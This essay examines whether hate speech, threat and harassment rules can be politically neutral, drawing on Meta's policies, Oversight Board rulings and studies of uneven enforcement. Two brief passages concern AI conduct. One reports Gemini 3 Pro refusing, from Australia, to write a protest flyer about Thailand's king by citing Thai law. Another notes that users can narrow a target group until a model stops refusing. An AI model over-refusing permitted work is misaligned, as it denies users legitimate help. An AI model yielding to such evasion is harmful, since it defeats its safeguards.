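The project's experience suggests that lists of protected groups may need more local adjustment than the rest of a hate speech rule. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) supports this with evidence from Singapore, where the targets of online hate varied sharply between three language communities but the threats and moral appeals in hateful posts were much the same. AI models labelled the posts in that study, so it cannot show whether people in those communities would agree about which posts are hateful. Many developers instead import a complete taxonomy.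 For example, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) used the 12 MLCommons categories to test Arabic models in *SalamahBench*.

### Values, knowledge, guidelines or noise

Disagreement between countries has at least four possible causes. People may have different values, lack local knowledge, interpret vague guidelines differently, or make mistakes.

Mistakes explain some disagreements between annotators, but not all. The HateXplain annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues found that people who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive had often highlighted the same words, which suggests that they had read the post carefully but set different thresholds for hate. The researchers could not tell whether culture or personal taste was responsible, because each post had only three annotators and they had no information about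 the annotators' backgrounds.

Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of guidelines by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups, which all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal opinions and had a kappa of 0.20. The second received a short definition of hate speech and did no better, at 0.15. The third received detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The 2026 paper *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* objects that annotators often disagree even with detailed guidelines, but it cites the experiment by Björn Ross and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which annotators saw at most Twitter's definition. Those annotators' low agreement is closer to the result for the short definition.

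Lee's and Bui's teams both used a general definition with a few examples, so more detailed guidelines might have increased agreement between countries. But as with Waseem and Hovy's eleven-point definition, greater agreement wouldn't show that people shared the values in the guidelines.

Some disagreement between annotators comes from missing knowledge. One meme in Multi3Hate had the caption "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German annotators called it hateful. Women in Cologne had reported hundreds of sexual offences committed on New Year's Eve in 2015, which started a national argument about refugees. Someone who had never heard of this would see a harmless remark about a holiday. Insults can also lose their force in translation, as Indonesian annotators reported in *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test of hate speech detection in Southeast Asian languages.

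Bui and colleagues tried to estimate how common each cause was. They asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why the two countries had labelled certain memes differently. About 54% of the explanations concerned social norms or sensitivity about minorities, which are close to values. Another 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes specific to one country, which are closer to local knowledge. Most of the rest cited ambiguity, and a few cited translation errors. These explanations are informed guesses, because the original annotators never explained their votes.

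*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that even specialists disagreed about the safety of AI answers on mental health, because they had different professional views of what a good answer should do.

To separate the four causes, researchers could show the same posts to large panels in several countries and vary the conditions at random:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
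|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ask the same people again a few weeks later | Many people reverse their own answers |
| Vague guidelines | Give half of each panel detailed guidelines | The gap between countries shrinks in that half |
| Missing knowledge | Give half of each panel notes on local slang and events | The gap shrinks for posts with local references |
| Different values | Ask what the post means, and separately whether the rule against it is right | People agree on the meaning but not on the rule |

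Researchers would need to combine these tests, because one cause of disagreement can hide another. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a vague policy often means making a moral choice. Detailed guidelines might therefore remove disagreement between annotators in two countries by imposing one country's values on both. Researchers would detect this by asking the annotators whether the rule is right.

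Without such tests, disagreement doesn't prove that a category is political. Annotators disagree even about parts of speech, as Röttger and colleagues note, and those aren't political categories. If Americans missed the point of the Cologne meme, the remedy is an explanation or a German reviewer. If they understood it and still thought it should stay online, they would disagree with the Germans about what people may say about refugees, which is a political question. Even then, the category would not necessarily be partisan in either country, because left and right might agree within each country, in Germany to remove the meme and in the United States to keep it.

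## Whether the boundaries can be drawn without taking a side

Before annotators label anything, the people who write their rules have decided which groups a hate rule protects, what counts as a threat and whose feelings a bullying rule considers. Disputes over individual posts reveal these decisions. The best documented disputes concern Meta, because journalists have obtained its internal guidance and the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, publishes its reasoning. In each dispute, a drafter would want to know whether different wording could have satisfied both sides.

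### White men and black children

In 2017 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, published documents that Facebook used to train its moderators. On one slide, Facebook asked which of three groups its hate speech rule protected (female drivers, black children or white men), and the correct answer was white men.

The rule covered slurs, curses, calls for violence and several other kinds of attack. It protected people on the basis of race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. A group defined by two of these traits also had protection. But when a description combined a protected trait with an unprotected one, Facebook called the group a "subset" and gave users more freedom to attack it. A group therefore had full protection only if every trait in its description was on the list:

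| Group | Traits in the description | Full protection? |
|---|---|---|
| White men | Race, sex | Yes |
| Black men | Race, sex | Yes |
| Black children | Race, age (not listed) | No |
| White children | Race, age (not listed) | No |
| Female drivers | Sex, driving (not listed) | No |
| Radicalised Muslims | Religion, radicalisation (not listed) | No |

The slide's comparison of white men with black children changes both race and age, which makes the rule look more favourable to white people than it was. Black children lost protection because age was not a protected trait, as ProPublica explained in a later article. By the same logic, the rule protected black men but not white children, though neither group was on the slide.

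The rule still produced results that angered people. After a terrorist attack in London, Clay Higgins, a Republican congressman, wrote of "radicalized" Muslims, "Hunt them, identify them, and kill them." Facebook left the post up because he had named only a subset of Muslims. Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote, "All white people are racist." Facebook removed her post and disabled her account for seven days.

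Danielle Citron, a law professor, objected that such colour-blindness would "protect the people who least need it". Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, answered that the company wanted consistent standards for a global community with very different ideas about what people should share. FIRE's *What’s caught in the wide net cast by hate speech policies?* accepted Facebook's right to police its content but questioned more broadly how judiciously the company used that right, since it was deleting nearly 300,000 posts a month as hate speech.

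Citron and Bickert disagreed about whether a rule should protect all races equally or give more protection to those with more to fear, and no wording can do both. Facebook chose equal protection, which matches what many conservatives mean by equality, while Citron's choice matches what many progressives mean by it. Equal protection may have the wider appeal, since the Americans surveyed by Solomon and colleagues removed more than half of the posts attacking White people.

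How to treat subsets of protected groups is a separate choice. According to ProPublica's source, Facebook allowed attacks on them because groups such as female drivers didn't seem especially sensitive and its default was to allow speech. This made the rule easy to evade, because someone who wanted to insult black people could insult black teenagers instead. Facebook later counted age as a protected trait when combined with another, which solved the problem for children. Protecting every subset would go too far the other way. Religion is a protected trait, so users could no longer attack bishops who had covered up abuse.

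A better wording might remove protection only when the attack concerns something the subset's members have done. This would still protect Black children but not the bishops. Both sides could probably accept that in principle, but they would then argue about the facts. Higgins may have meant people who plan bombings, while another user might call anyone who attends a conservative mosque "radicalised".

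In September 2026 it was still hard to distinguish an attack on a whole group from an attack on part of it. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* concerned a fabricated video of a Labour councillor in Scotland, in which she appears to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women". Meta left it up, arguing that it accused only some refugees. Most of the board thought it accused refugees as a whole of sexual violence, which made it hate speech, and ordered Meta to remove it. A minority thought the target was the councillor's supposed opinions, which made the video political speech that deserved more protection. The rule's wording did not settle whether "they" in the quoted sentence meant all refugees.

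A developer has to make the same choices when a user asks a model to write about a group. One user might want a comic monologue about why white people are racist, and another might want the same monologue about black people. A developer who agrees with Bickert will have the model treat both requests alike, while one who agrees with Citron might have it write only the first. A user can also narrow the target until the model stops refusing. Unlike a moderator, though, a model can offer an alternative. It could write Higgins a speech against people who plan bombings. That would suit him if terrorists were his target, but a user who blames the religion itself would complain that the model had removed the argument.

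### Immigration and border policy

ProPublica's documents also indicate that Donald Trump's posts about banning Muslim immigration broke Facebook's rule against "calls for exclusion" of a protected group. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Mark Zuckerberg ordered an exemption for the posts. Facebook thus took one side on the ban in its written rule and the other in an unwritten exception for one candidate.

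The company also made migrants a "quasi-protected" category after large numbers of Syrians reached Europe. Its rules banned calls for violence against them and dehumanising generalisations about them, but allowed calls to exclude them. Users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth". The company was trying to allow arguments about border control while banning the language of vermin and disease. Most people on both sides of the immigration debate might accept that aim, but they would still disagree about hostile adjectives such as "filthy", which the rules treated as part of the argument.

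The category is still unsettled. In September 2026, the Oversight Board announced that it would review a post about migration into and out of Ukraine, including the possibility of African immigrants filling the country's labour shortage (*Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case*, 2026).

### Meta's January 2025 rewrite

When Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" in January 2025, it kept gender identity and sexual orientation on its list of protected characteristics but allowed more hostile claims about them. Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) sets out the main changes:

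| Statement | Before January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A protected group does not or should not exist | Banned in the most serious tier | Meta deleted the rule |
| Transgender women should not compete in women's sport | Allowed under unpublished guidance | Allowed in the published policy |
| Transgender women should not use women's bathrooms | Allowed only if a specialist team reviewed the post | Allowed by default |
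| Gay or transgender people are mentally ill | Banned as a claim of inferiority | Allowed |

Part of the rewrite therefore published exceptions that Meta was already making. The board welcomed that, because users could now see the rules. But it objected that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published no assessment of their effects on human rights.

The most disputed change exempted "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation" from the ban on insults. Meta justified this by citing political and religious debate about these subjects and the casual use of words like "weird". In the Cato Institute's survey, most liberals but few conservatives said such a claim about transgender people was hate speech, so a ban would have enforced a judgement that most conservatives reject.

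However, Meta's reason applies to more than the two characteristics it named. People have debated religion for much longer than gender identity, and some atheists describe faith as a delusion. Yet Meta's policy lets users say that gay people are mentally ill but not that Catholics are. A consistent policy would either allow such claims about every group, or forbid them about every group but let users criticise beliefs and practices. Under the second option, someone could argue that homosexuality is sinful or that Catholicism is irrational, but not that gay people or Catholics are mentally ill. Some conservatives would still find this unfair, because they regard being transgender as a medical condition and can't express that view without describing people as ill.

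Meta's wording also caused an argument unrelated to what users could post. The exception refers to discourse about "transgenderism", a word the board thought presents being transgender as an ideology. The board told Meta to frame its rules neutrally and suggested "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation". That is an improvement, although some critics of transgender rights reject the concept of gender identity. "Debate about transgender and gay people" would avoid both theories and permit the same posts.

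Meta was free to ignore the advice, since only the board's decisions on individual posts bind it. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reported that the company kept the word. Wiggins (2026) found in *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* that Meta still listed the recommendation as "assessing feasibility" in March 2026. Meta had therefore not adopted an available wording that required neither side to give anything up.

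### Two videos of transgender people

The board's ruling concerned two videos from 2024. In the first, a woman at an American university films herself confronting a transgender woman in the women's bathroom. The caption calls the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and asks why people tolerate this. The second shows a transgender girl winning a state championship race. It names her, though she was under 18, and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". Describing a transgender person as the sex they don't identify with is called misgendering.

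Meta left both videos up, and in April 2025 a majority of the board agreed. According to The Washington Post's *Anti-trans posts pass muster under Meta’s new hate-speech rules* (2025), two top executives, Joel Kaplan and Nick Clegg, had warned the board that the cases were politically sensitive but had not told it how to rule.

No member found a violation of the new hate policy, but they disagreed about the old one. The majority thought that "thinks he's a girl" denied one person's membership of a group, whereas the deleted rule had covered only claims that the whole group did not exist. The minority thought the phrase implied that every transgender identity is a delusion. They split the same way over whether the post called for exclusion. The woman in the bathroom asks, "Do you think that's OK?" The majority thought the exchange was rude but not a call for the student to leave. The minority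 thought that the post's overall aim, read in context, was to exclude transgender women.

The members then applied the six-factor Rabat test for incitement and again reached opposite results. The majority saw no call for violence and no imminent danger. The minority pointed out that transgender people are four times more likely than others to suffer violent crime, and that the account that posted the videos had links to several cases of harassment and threats. Part of this disagreement is about evidence, so better research on what happens after such posts could reduce it. But some members of the majority added that Meta was free to adopt a stricter rule against misgendering. In their view, human rights law allows either policy, so the company has to choose between them.

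In a public comment on the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), a British commenter argued that there is "no judgment or hatred implied in stating factual reality". The minority on the board considered such a statement about a named person an attack. A hate rule could avoid deciding between these views by covering only threats, slurs and comparisons to animals, which are objectionable whichever side is right about gender. But transgender people who face constant misgendering would reasonably say that this rule leaves out most of what they experience.

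The meaning of a slur depends on who uses it. In May 2026 the board ruled on a Brazilian Instagram post that celebrated older lesbian couples and included the phrase "Toda sapatão é uma potência", roughly "Every dyke is powerful". Meta had removed the post as hateful, although its policy allows people to use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way. Meta restored the post after the board took up the case. This exception is harder to apply when a user asks a model for a similar slogan, because the model can't use the slur about itself and usually can't check whether the user is a lesbian. The developer has to trust the user's account, judge the text by its tone, or ban the word for everyone, including the people who reclaimed it.

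### "Death to Khamenei"

Even a rule against death threats requires someone to decide what counts as a threat. Meta's rule on violence and incitement, which forbids "threats that could lead to death (and other forms of high-severity violence)", is based on a "credible threat" standard from Facebook's early years. Jud Hoffman, who helped write the company's first detailed rules, told ProPublica that his team drew on Mill's harm principle to develop the standard, which allowed threats that nobody was likely to carry out.

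In July 2022 a user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, in a Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. His beard formed a fist around a chained and blindfolded woman. The Farsi caption used the phrase *marg bar* (literally "death to") against the government and Khamenei. A moderator removed the post, and Facebook stopped the user from creating content for seven days and from posting in groups for 30.

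The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) revealed that Meta's decision depended on guidance that users could not read. Meta generally allowed "death to" statements, on the grounds that death "is not itself a method of violence". But moderators had to remove them if the target fell into one of the "high-risk" categories on a confidential list, which included heads of state, candidates for office, activists and journalists. Moderators could not consider context, so they had to treat a slogan against a ruler the same way as a death wish against a reporter.

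Meta argued that it needed "bright-line" rules because moderators can't investigate the meaning of every post, and that heads of state face a risk of assassination. After the board selected the case, Meta restored the post for its value to public debate but maintained that it had broken the rule. Critics of the government use the official "National Day of Hijab and Chastity" for protests, and that day had passed by the time Meta restored the post.

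The board found no violation. Its language experts explained that Iranian protesters commonly use *marg bar* to mean "down with". The board contrasted the slogan with "*marg bar* Salman Rushdie", which would be dangerous because of the religious ruling calling for the novelist's death and the recent attempt to kill him. It also thought that saying "death to" a politician in English would be a real threat during an event like the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. The board concluded that no universal rule on such phrases was possible.

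Meta then allowed the slogan from January 23, 2023, but only in the context of the protests happening at the time, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader*. The board later found that Instagram posts containing the phrase had increased by about 30%, with no significant change on Facebook, according to Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests*.

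The argument from language is fairly neutral. If *marg bar* means "down with" when protesters chant it, it should mean the same when supporters of the Iranian government chant it about America. The board's other criteria for when Meta should allow such slogans are more political. They include systematic restrictions on free expression and the repression of dissent. Few people outside the Iranian government would dispute that Iran met that description, but a company applying these criteria everywhere would have to decide which governments are repressive. Supporters of an elected leader with authoritarian habits would call a finding against him partisan.

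A drafter could leave out that criterion and ask only whether speakers of the language normally use the phrase as a political slogan, and whether the target faces a specific danger. This wording would protect opponents of every government. Applying it would require moderators who know the language and have time to think, which Meta said it could not provide on a large scale.

An AI model has more time for each request and often knows the language, so the case for a crude rule is weaker. But a model translating the cartoon's caption still faces a choice between the literal "death to", which makes the protesters sound murderous, and "down with", which may understate their anger. It can give both and explain the difference, but the developer's safety classifier may block the translation as a threat if it checks only the literal English.

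### Calls to kill Russian soldiers

Meta had allowed "death to Khamenei" during three earlier periods in Iran, in 2019 and 2021. It told the board it had become reluctant to do so again because of public criticism of an exception it had made in another crisis, which the board identified as the war in Ukraine.

Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Meta relaxed its rules for users in the region. The public learned of this on March 10. A spokesperson then said Meta was allowing speech such as "death to the Russian invaders" but not credible calls for violence against Russian civilians. According to Axios' *Facebook, Instagram loosen some hate speech restrictions amid Russian invasion* (2022), the exception covered 12 countries, including Russia. Users there could call for the death of Vladimir Putin or of Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, unless the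 post named other targets or contained two signs that the threat was credible, such as a location.

Russia's embassy in Washington demanded that the US authorities stop Meta's "extremist activities". Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the exception as protecting people's right to speak in self-defence against an invasion. But *Facebook parent Meta now says you actually can’t post ‘Death to Putin’* (Wagner, 2022) reports that he narrowed it within days. Only users in Ukraine could now call for violence against the invaders, and nobody could call for the death of a head of state. Al Arabiya's *Meta narrows guidance to restrict calls for assassination of a head* (2022) quotes his assurance that Meta "stands against Russophobia" and would not tolerate discrimination or violence towards Russians on its platform.

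Applying the ordinary rule would not have been neutral in effect. It would have treated a Ukrainian who urged neighbours to shoot at advancing tanks like anyone else calling for killing, while the Russian government could wage the war without posting about it. But making the exception required Meta to make a judgement about the war, namely that Russia was the aggressor. The decision was easy to defend because most governments had reached the same conclusion.

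Critics asked what principle the company was following. CJR's *War in Ukraine is the latest platform moderation challenge* (2022) cites Will Oremus of The Washington Post, who wondered how it would apply in Kashmir, Nagorno-Karabakh, Yemen or the West Bank. Emerson Brooking, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, thought no company could write a wartime policy with enough nuance, because wars consist of violence and hatred.

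Brooking may be too pessimistic. The laws of war distinguish soldiers from civilians regardless of who started the fighting. A platform could do the same by allowing calls to fight enemy soldiers in any armed conflict and banning calls to attack civilians. It would not have to judge who the aggressor was. Ukrainians would probably resent this rule, since it would also let Russians call for the killing of Ukrainian soldiers. The rule would be hardest to apply to insurgencies, where the two sides disagree about who is a soldier.

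One user might ask an AI model for a poem urging Ukrainians to kill the invaders, and another might ask for a poem urging Russians to finish the job. A developer could have the model write both, neither or only the first. Only the third option requires taking a position on the war, but many people would think a model that treated the two requests alike had overlooked the most important fact, that Russia invaded Ukraine.

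### What "unlawful" leaves to governments

Drafters can try to avoid such judgements by forbidding only unlawful violence. Llama Guard's definition of violent crimes, for example, includes "unlawful violence toward people", such as terrorism and murder. The word "unlawful" separates an assault from a boxing match or a lawful arrest without further explanation, but it also makes the rule depend on whoever decides what is lawful.

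Critics of what harm lists leave out have already pointed out that a rule defined by crime can overlook violence that a state authorises, such as police firing on a banned demonstration. In a war, the law can also differ between the two sides, so a call to shoot Russian soldiers in Ukraine could be a crime in Moscow but is a patriotic appeal in Kyiv.

Facebook had earlier tried to draw the line by the status of states, with a rule that banned praise for "violence to resist occupation of an internationally recognized state". Willner, who led the team that wrote the company's early rules, told ProPublica that Facebook had not wanted to decide "who is a freedom fighter". But banning praise for armed resistance to an occupation decided the matter anyway. ProPublica links the rule to deleted posts in Palestine, Kashmir, Western Sahara and Crimea, where many Ukrainians reported bans after Russia's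 occupation in 2014. In 2022, the company let Ukrainians call for the deaths of Russian soldiers.

Facebook dropped the rule and redefined terrorism as premeditated violence by nongovernmental organisations for a political, religious or ideological aim. This definition excludes all acts by governments. Facebook also relied partly on the US State Department's list of terrorist organisations. A Pakistani newspaper found that 41 of the 64 groups banned in Pakistan were active on the platform, so the company was following some governments' lists more closely than others'.

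The alternatives to "unlawful" each leave the hard cases to someone:

| What the rule forbids people to encourage | Who settles hard cases | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any violence | Almost nobody needs to | Covers a recruiting speech for a country under attack |
| Violence that national law forbids | Each government | Excuses violence that a state has authorised |
| Violence that international law forbids | International courts and UN bodies | Rulings take years, and some states ignore them |
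| Violence against civilians | Whoever identifies the civilians | Allows each army's supporters to urge the killing of the other's soldiers |
| Unjustified violence | The company | Requires an open political judgement |

For murder, robbery and most domestic crime, all five wordings give the same answer, and "unlawful" does little harm. They give different answers for war, rebellion and policing. A drafter who wants to favour neither states nor rebels might use "unlawful" for ordinary crime and the civilian standard for armed conflict. Someone would still have to decide when unrest has become a war, and governments often deny that it has.

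A country's laws can also affect how AI models respond to people elsewhere. Years ago, Google blocked a video mocking the King of Thailand, but only for computers in Thailand. In the Oversight Board's study of AI models, the Board sent its requests from Australia, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro still cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarch when it refused to write a protest flyer about the king.

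### Less protection for public figures

Meta's bullying policy has four tiers. The first protects everyone from the worst abuse, such as certain threats, and the others protect people according to their age and public role. Public figures include politicians, candidates, people with over a million followers and people who receive substantial news coverage. They have less protection so that the public can criticise them.

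The left and the right can both accept this reason, since each has politicians to defend and to attack. Under the rules in the Khamenei case, heads of state had more protection than ordinary people from death wishes, while the bullying policy gives them less protection from insults. Both make sense, because assassins are more likely to target powerful people, who also deserve more scrutiny.

The disagreement is about who counts as powerful. Two Oversight Board decisions in September 2026 treated women in AI-generated videos differently. A fabricated video of a Scottish councillor did not break the bullying rule because she was an elected official, and Meta had to remove it only because of what it implied about refugees. In the other case, the board required Meta to remove a video that bullied a young Muslim campaigner by manipulating her likeness (Oversight Board, *Case Decisions and Policy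 Advisory Opinions*). Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the board made nine recommendations in all.

A local councillor holds public office but has few of a national politician's resources, and the board noted that less prominent figures often can't respond effectively to such videos. Public figures usually get less protection because citizens need to be able to criticise what they have said, but this councillor had not said what the video attributed to her. A clearer rule would give public figures less protection from criticism and mockery, but the same protection as everyone else from realistic fabrications. It would not obviously favour either party. People might still disagree about satire, because a good parody can sound realistic.

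Models can apply such a rule before anyone publishes anything. If a user asks for an invented speech by the councillor, the model can make the parody obvious or label it. But if a user asks for an insulting poem about someone the model has no information about, it can't determine whether the target is a mayor or a classmate. A developer that favours free expression will have the model accept the user's claim that the target has a public role, while a more cautious developer will have it ask for evidence or refuse.

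### Whether misgendering is harassment

Whether Meta prohibits misgendering depends on the target and, for most adults, on whether the target reports it. The third tier of Meta's bullying policy bans "claims about ... gender identity", which Meta confirmed to the Oversight Board includes misgendering. This ban protects private adults only if they report the post themselves. It protects private minors, and minors who have become public figures involuntarily, even if they don't report it. It doesn't protect adult public figures or minors whom Meta considers voluntary public figures.

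The transgender woman in the bathroom video was a private adult and had not reported it, so the board agreed unanimously that the rule did not apply. Meta said it would have found a violation if she had, so under its standard the caption was potential harassment that became a violation only if she reported it.

Self-reporting has some appeal as a neutral procedure because the person described decides whether the words are insulting, so the company doesn't have to decide whether they are insulting in general. It also protects people who joke about themselves or don't mind. But she may not know the video exists, and nine other people's reports could not substitute for hers. The board recommended letting users name trusted accounts that could report on their behalf. Self-reporting also leaves the political decision with the company, which has already chosen which claims a person may report.

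The athlete's case depended on whether she had sought attention. Meta classed her as a voluntary public figure, partly because she had spoken to a school newspaper about her transition a year earlier. The whole board agreed that the interview was not enough to justify this. The majority still accepted the classification, reasoning that she had chosen to compete in a state championship after earlier press coverage and could expect comment. The minority answered that she had sought to run a race, and that reporters were drawn by her gender identity, which she could not control. Under Meta's approach, they wrote, a child in her position must either give up her sport or face bullies.

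GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, sided with the minority and argued that the posts broke Meta's bullying policy. But a different reading of that policy might not have changed the outcome. Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* cites the posts' newsworthiness, and the company told the board it would have kept both up for that reason even if they had violated its rules.

The two sides might agree on a rule about conduct that doesn't mention gender. It could forbid filming an identifiable private person in a bathroom and publishing the footage for others to mock, whatever the caption. It could also forbid adults from directing hostile attention at a named child. Someone who thinks bathrooms should be separated by biological sex could accept both prohibitions and still argue for that policy without publishing footage of a stranger. Meta rejects part of this rule, since it doesn't remove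 footage merely because it shows an identifiable person filmed in a private setting without consent. The rule would also leave misgendering itself unregulated, which is what one side wants.

A platform can leave the question open by allowing both kinds of post, but a model often can't because it has to write the text itself. If a user asks for a report on the championship race, the model must call the winner "she" or "he", or repeat the winner's name in every sentence. Repeating the name works in a short text but soon becomes awkward, and readers on both sides may notice that the model is avoiding pronouns. The developer also can't wait for the athlete to complain, since the athlete will never see the conversation.

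Developers can choose different defaults for different tasks. In its own reports, a model might refer to a person by the pronouns that person uses. It might also follow the user's wording in an opinion article that argues for sex-based categories, and refuse to write abusive messages to the person. Many people on both sides could tolerate that arrangement because it lets each side express its view. But the first default follows one side's understanding of what makes someone a woman, and a default based on biological sex would follow the other's.

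## Whether uneven enforcement shows political bias

Moderators can enforce a well-written rule unevenly, and critics often infer uneven enforcement from the results alone. In 2024 JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, blamed political bias for the more frequent punishment of conservatives on social media, the libertarian magazine Reason reported. This inference doesn't account for how often each side breaks the rules.

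Suppose the supporters of two parties each publish 100,000 posts, and 1% of party A's posts and 2% of party B's break a rule. A platform that removes every rule-breaking post and no others will remove 1,000 posts from A and 2,000 from B. It has treated both parties alike. But two biased platforms could produce the same totals, as these invented figures show:

| Platform | Rule-breaking posts (A, B) | What it removes | Removals (A, B) |
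|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 1,000, 2,000 | Every rule-breaking post | 1,000, 2,000 |
| Lenient towards A | 2,000, 2,000 | Half of A's rule-breaking posts and all of B's | 1,000, 2,000 |
| Harsh towards B | 1,000, 1,000 | Every rule-breaking post, plus 1,000 harmless posts from B | 1,000, 2,000 |

To tell these platforms apart, an investigator must find out what share of each party's posts break the rule, and must check some of the individual decisions.

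Real platforms also make mistakes. Let *p* be the share of a party's posts that break the rule, *t* the share of those posts that the platform removes, and *f* the share of harmless posts that it removes by mistake. The share of all the party's posts that it removes is then:

*r* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If the platform catches 80% of rule-breaking posts and wrongly removes 0.5% of harmless ones, whoever wrote them, it will remove 1,295 posts from party A and 2,090 from party B. The ratio of B's removals to A's falls from 2 to about 1.6. Mistakes make up 38% of A's removals and 23% of B's. Supporters of the party that breaks the rule less often can correctly complain that a larger share of their removals were wrong, even though the platform's error rates are the same for both parties.

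### Suspensions after the 2020 election

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US presidential election. Twitter was 4.4 times more likely to suspend Donald Trump's supporters than Joe Biden's, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. But Trump's supporters had shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

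That comparison would prove little if liberal fact-checkers had decided which sites were low-quality, so the researchers had politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate 60 news sites. The difference between the two camps remained, even when only Republicans did the rating. A platform that punished people for sharing unreliable news, regardless of their politics, would still have punished more of Trump's supporters.

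The Oxford Internet Institute's *Social media users actions rather than biased policies could drive differences*, which announced the study, concludes that the imbalance in suspensions "does not constitute evidence of inherent biases" in the companies' policies. This is a narrower claim than that Twitter was unbiased. Twitter did not publish its reason for each suspension, so sharing unreliable news is a possible but unproven explanation for the gap.

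Rating whole websites is also crude, because an unreliable site can publish a true article. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) looked at individual posts instead. It used Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users propose corrections to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful, which is similar to Stray's standard of equal approval.

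About 70% of the 19,569 English-language notes that reached this standard between January 2023 and June 2024 concerned posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as concerned posts by Democrats. The gap arose because users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and those notes were about 1.5 times as likely to succeed (10.4% against 6.8%). Partisanship among note-writers might explain the larger number of proposals, since Democrats could simply complain more. It does not easily explain the higher success rate, because many weak complaints should lower that rate. For example, only 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Biden's posts succeeded.

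Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans simply posted more. In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Democrats still wrote more than Republicans, although the gap had narrowed since Elon Musk bought the company. The exact ratio is less certain, because the researchers inferred people's party mainly from the accounts they followed, and two other ways of inferring party gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. Notes also exist only for posts that somebody chose to challenge. Still, the findings are good evidence that a method designed to require agreement across political divisions can burden one party more than the other.

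### How a rule selects whose conduct counts

These studies take a rule against misinformation as given. *Reason*, in covering the research by Mosleh and colleagues, expected readers to object to the word "misinformation" itself. One version of the objection is that a company, by choosing what to forbid, decides which side will break its rules more often.

Suppose 2% of posts by party B's supporters link to unreliable news, 2% of posts by party A's supporters call all police officers murderers, and each group rarely does what the other does. Even with perfect enforcement, a platform that bans only the links will remove mostly B's posts, and one that bans only the insults will remove mostly A's. Comparing base rates of rule-breaking can't establish which rule is fairer, because those rates depend on which rule the platform adopted.

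The Republican raters' judgments in the Twitter study partly answer this objection. If Republicans also distrust the sites, the standard of quality is not specific to one party. But people can agree that a site is unreliable and still disagree about whether to punish users who link to it. Democrats and Republicans similarly disagreed about removing false headlines in the survey by Appel, Pan and Roberts.

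A critic also has to name comparable conduct that the rule ignores, as with complaints about omitted harms. If one party's supporters more often post false dates for an election, a ban on false election dates will burden them more. Those supporters have a strong complaint only if the other party's supporters mislead voters in some other way that the platform allows.

*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users* (2021), by Oliver Haimson and colleagues, found that similar complaints about removals can have different causes. Among the social media users surveyed, conservatives, transgender people and Black people all reported more removals than other participants. Conservatives often described posts that platforms had classed as offensive, hateful or false, including posts about Covid. Transgender participants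 described posts about transgender issues, and posts that platforms had removed as "adult" even though the posts followed the guidelines. Black participants often described posts about racism.

Haimson and colleagues concluded that the conservatives' removals often followed the platforms' rules, while many of the transgender and Black participants' removals were mistakes or fell into grey areas. Even if platforms enforce their rules evenly, a group that breaks them less often will have a larger share of mistakes among its removals, but that would not explain why transgender and Black participants also reported more removals overall. The evidence is limited because participants described their own posts. The conclusion also requires judgements about the rules. Some of the transgender participants' posts criticised men or white people, and whether such a post breaks a hate rule depends on whether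 the rule protects every race and sex equally, as Facebook's did in 2017.

### Biased rules, biased application and unequal behaviour

A complaint about uneven enforcement can concern the rule, the way people or software apply it, or a model's behaviour when no known rule explains it. Each needs different evidence:

| Complaint | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased rule | The wording restricts one side's conduct and leaves comparable conduct by the other side alone | Assume perfect enforcement and ask whether one side would still have a fair complaint |
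| Biased application | Moderators or classifiers treat similar cases differently under the same wording | Submit matched cases that differ only in the political side or group they mention |
| Unequal behaviour | A model answers similar requests differently, although no known rule tells it to | Repeat matched requests many times, then look for the cause in the model's training and instructions |

A platform that bans insults to the king but permits insults to republicans has a biased rule. If a platform bans threats against all politicians but its moderators overlook threats against one party, it is applying its rule in a biased way. Unequal behaviour does not by itself establish political bias. A model might mock one president and decline to mock another because of unintended patterns in its training data, or because only the second request involves a real danger.

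AI systems are easier to test than human moderators in one respect. A researcher can send the same sentence thousands of times and change only the name of the group, so the results don't depend on which group's supporters break the rules more often in real life.

### The same sentence about different groups

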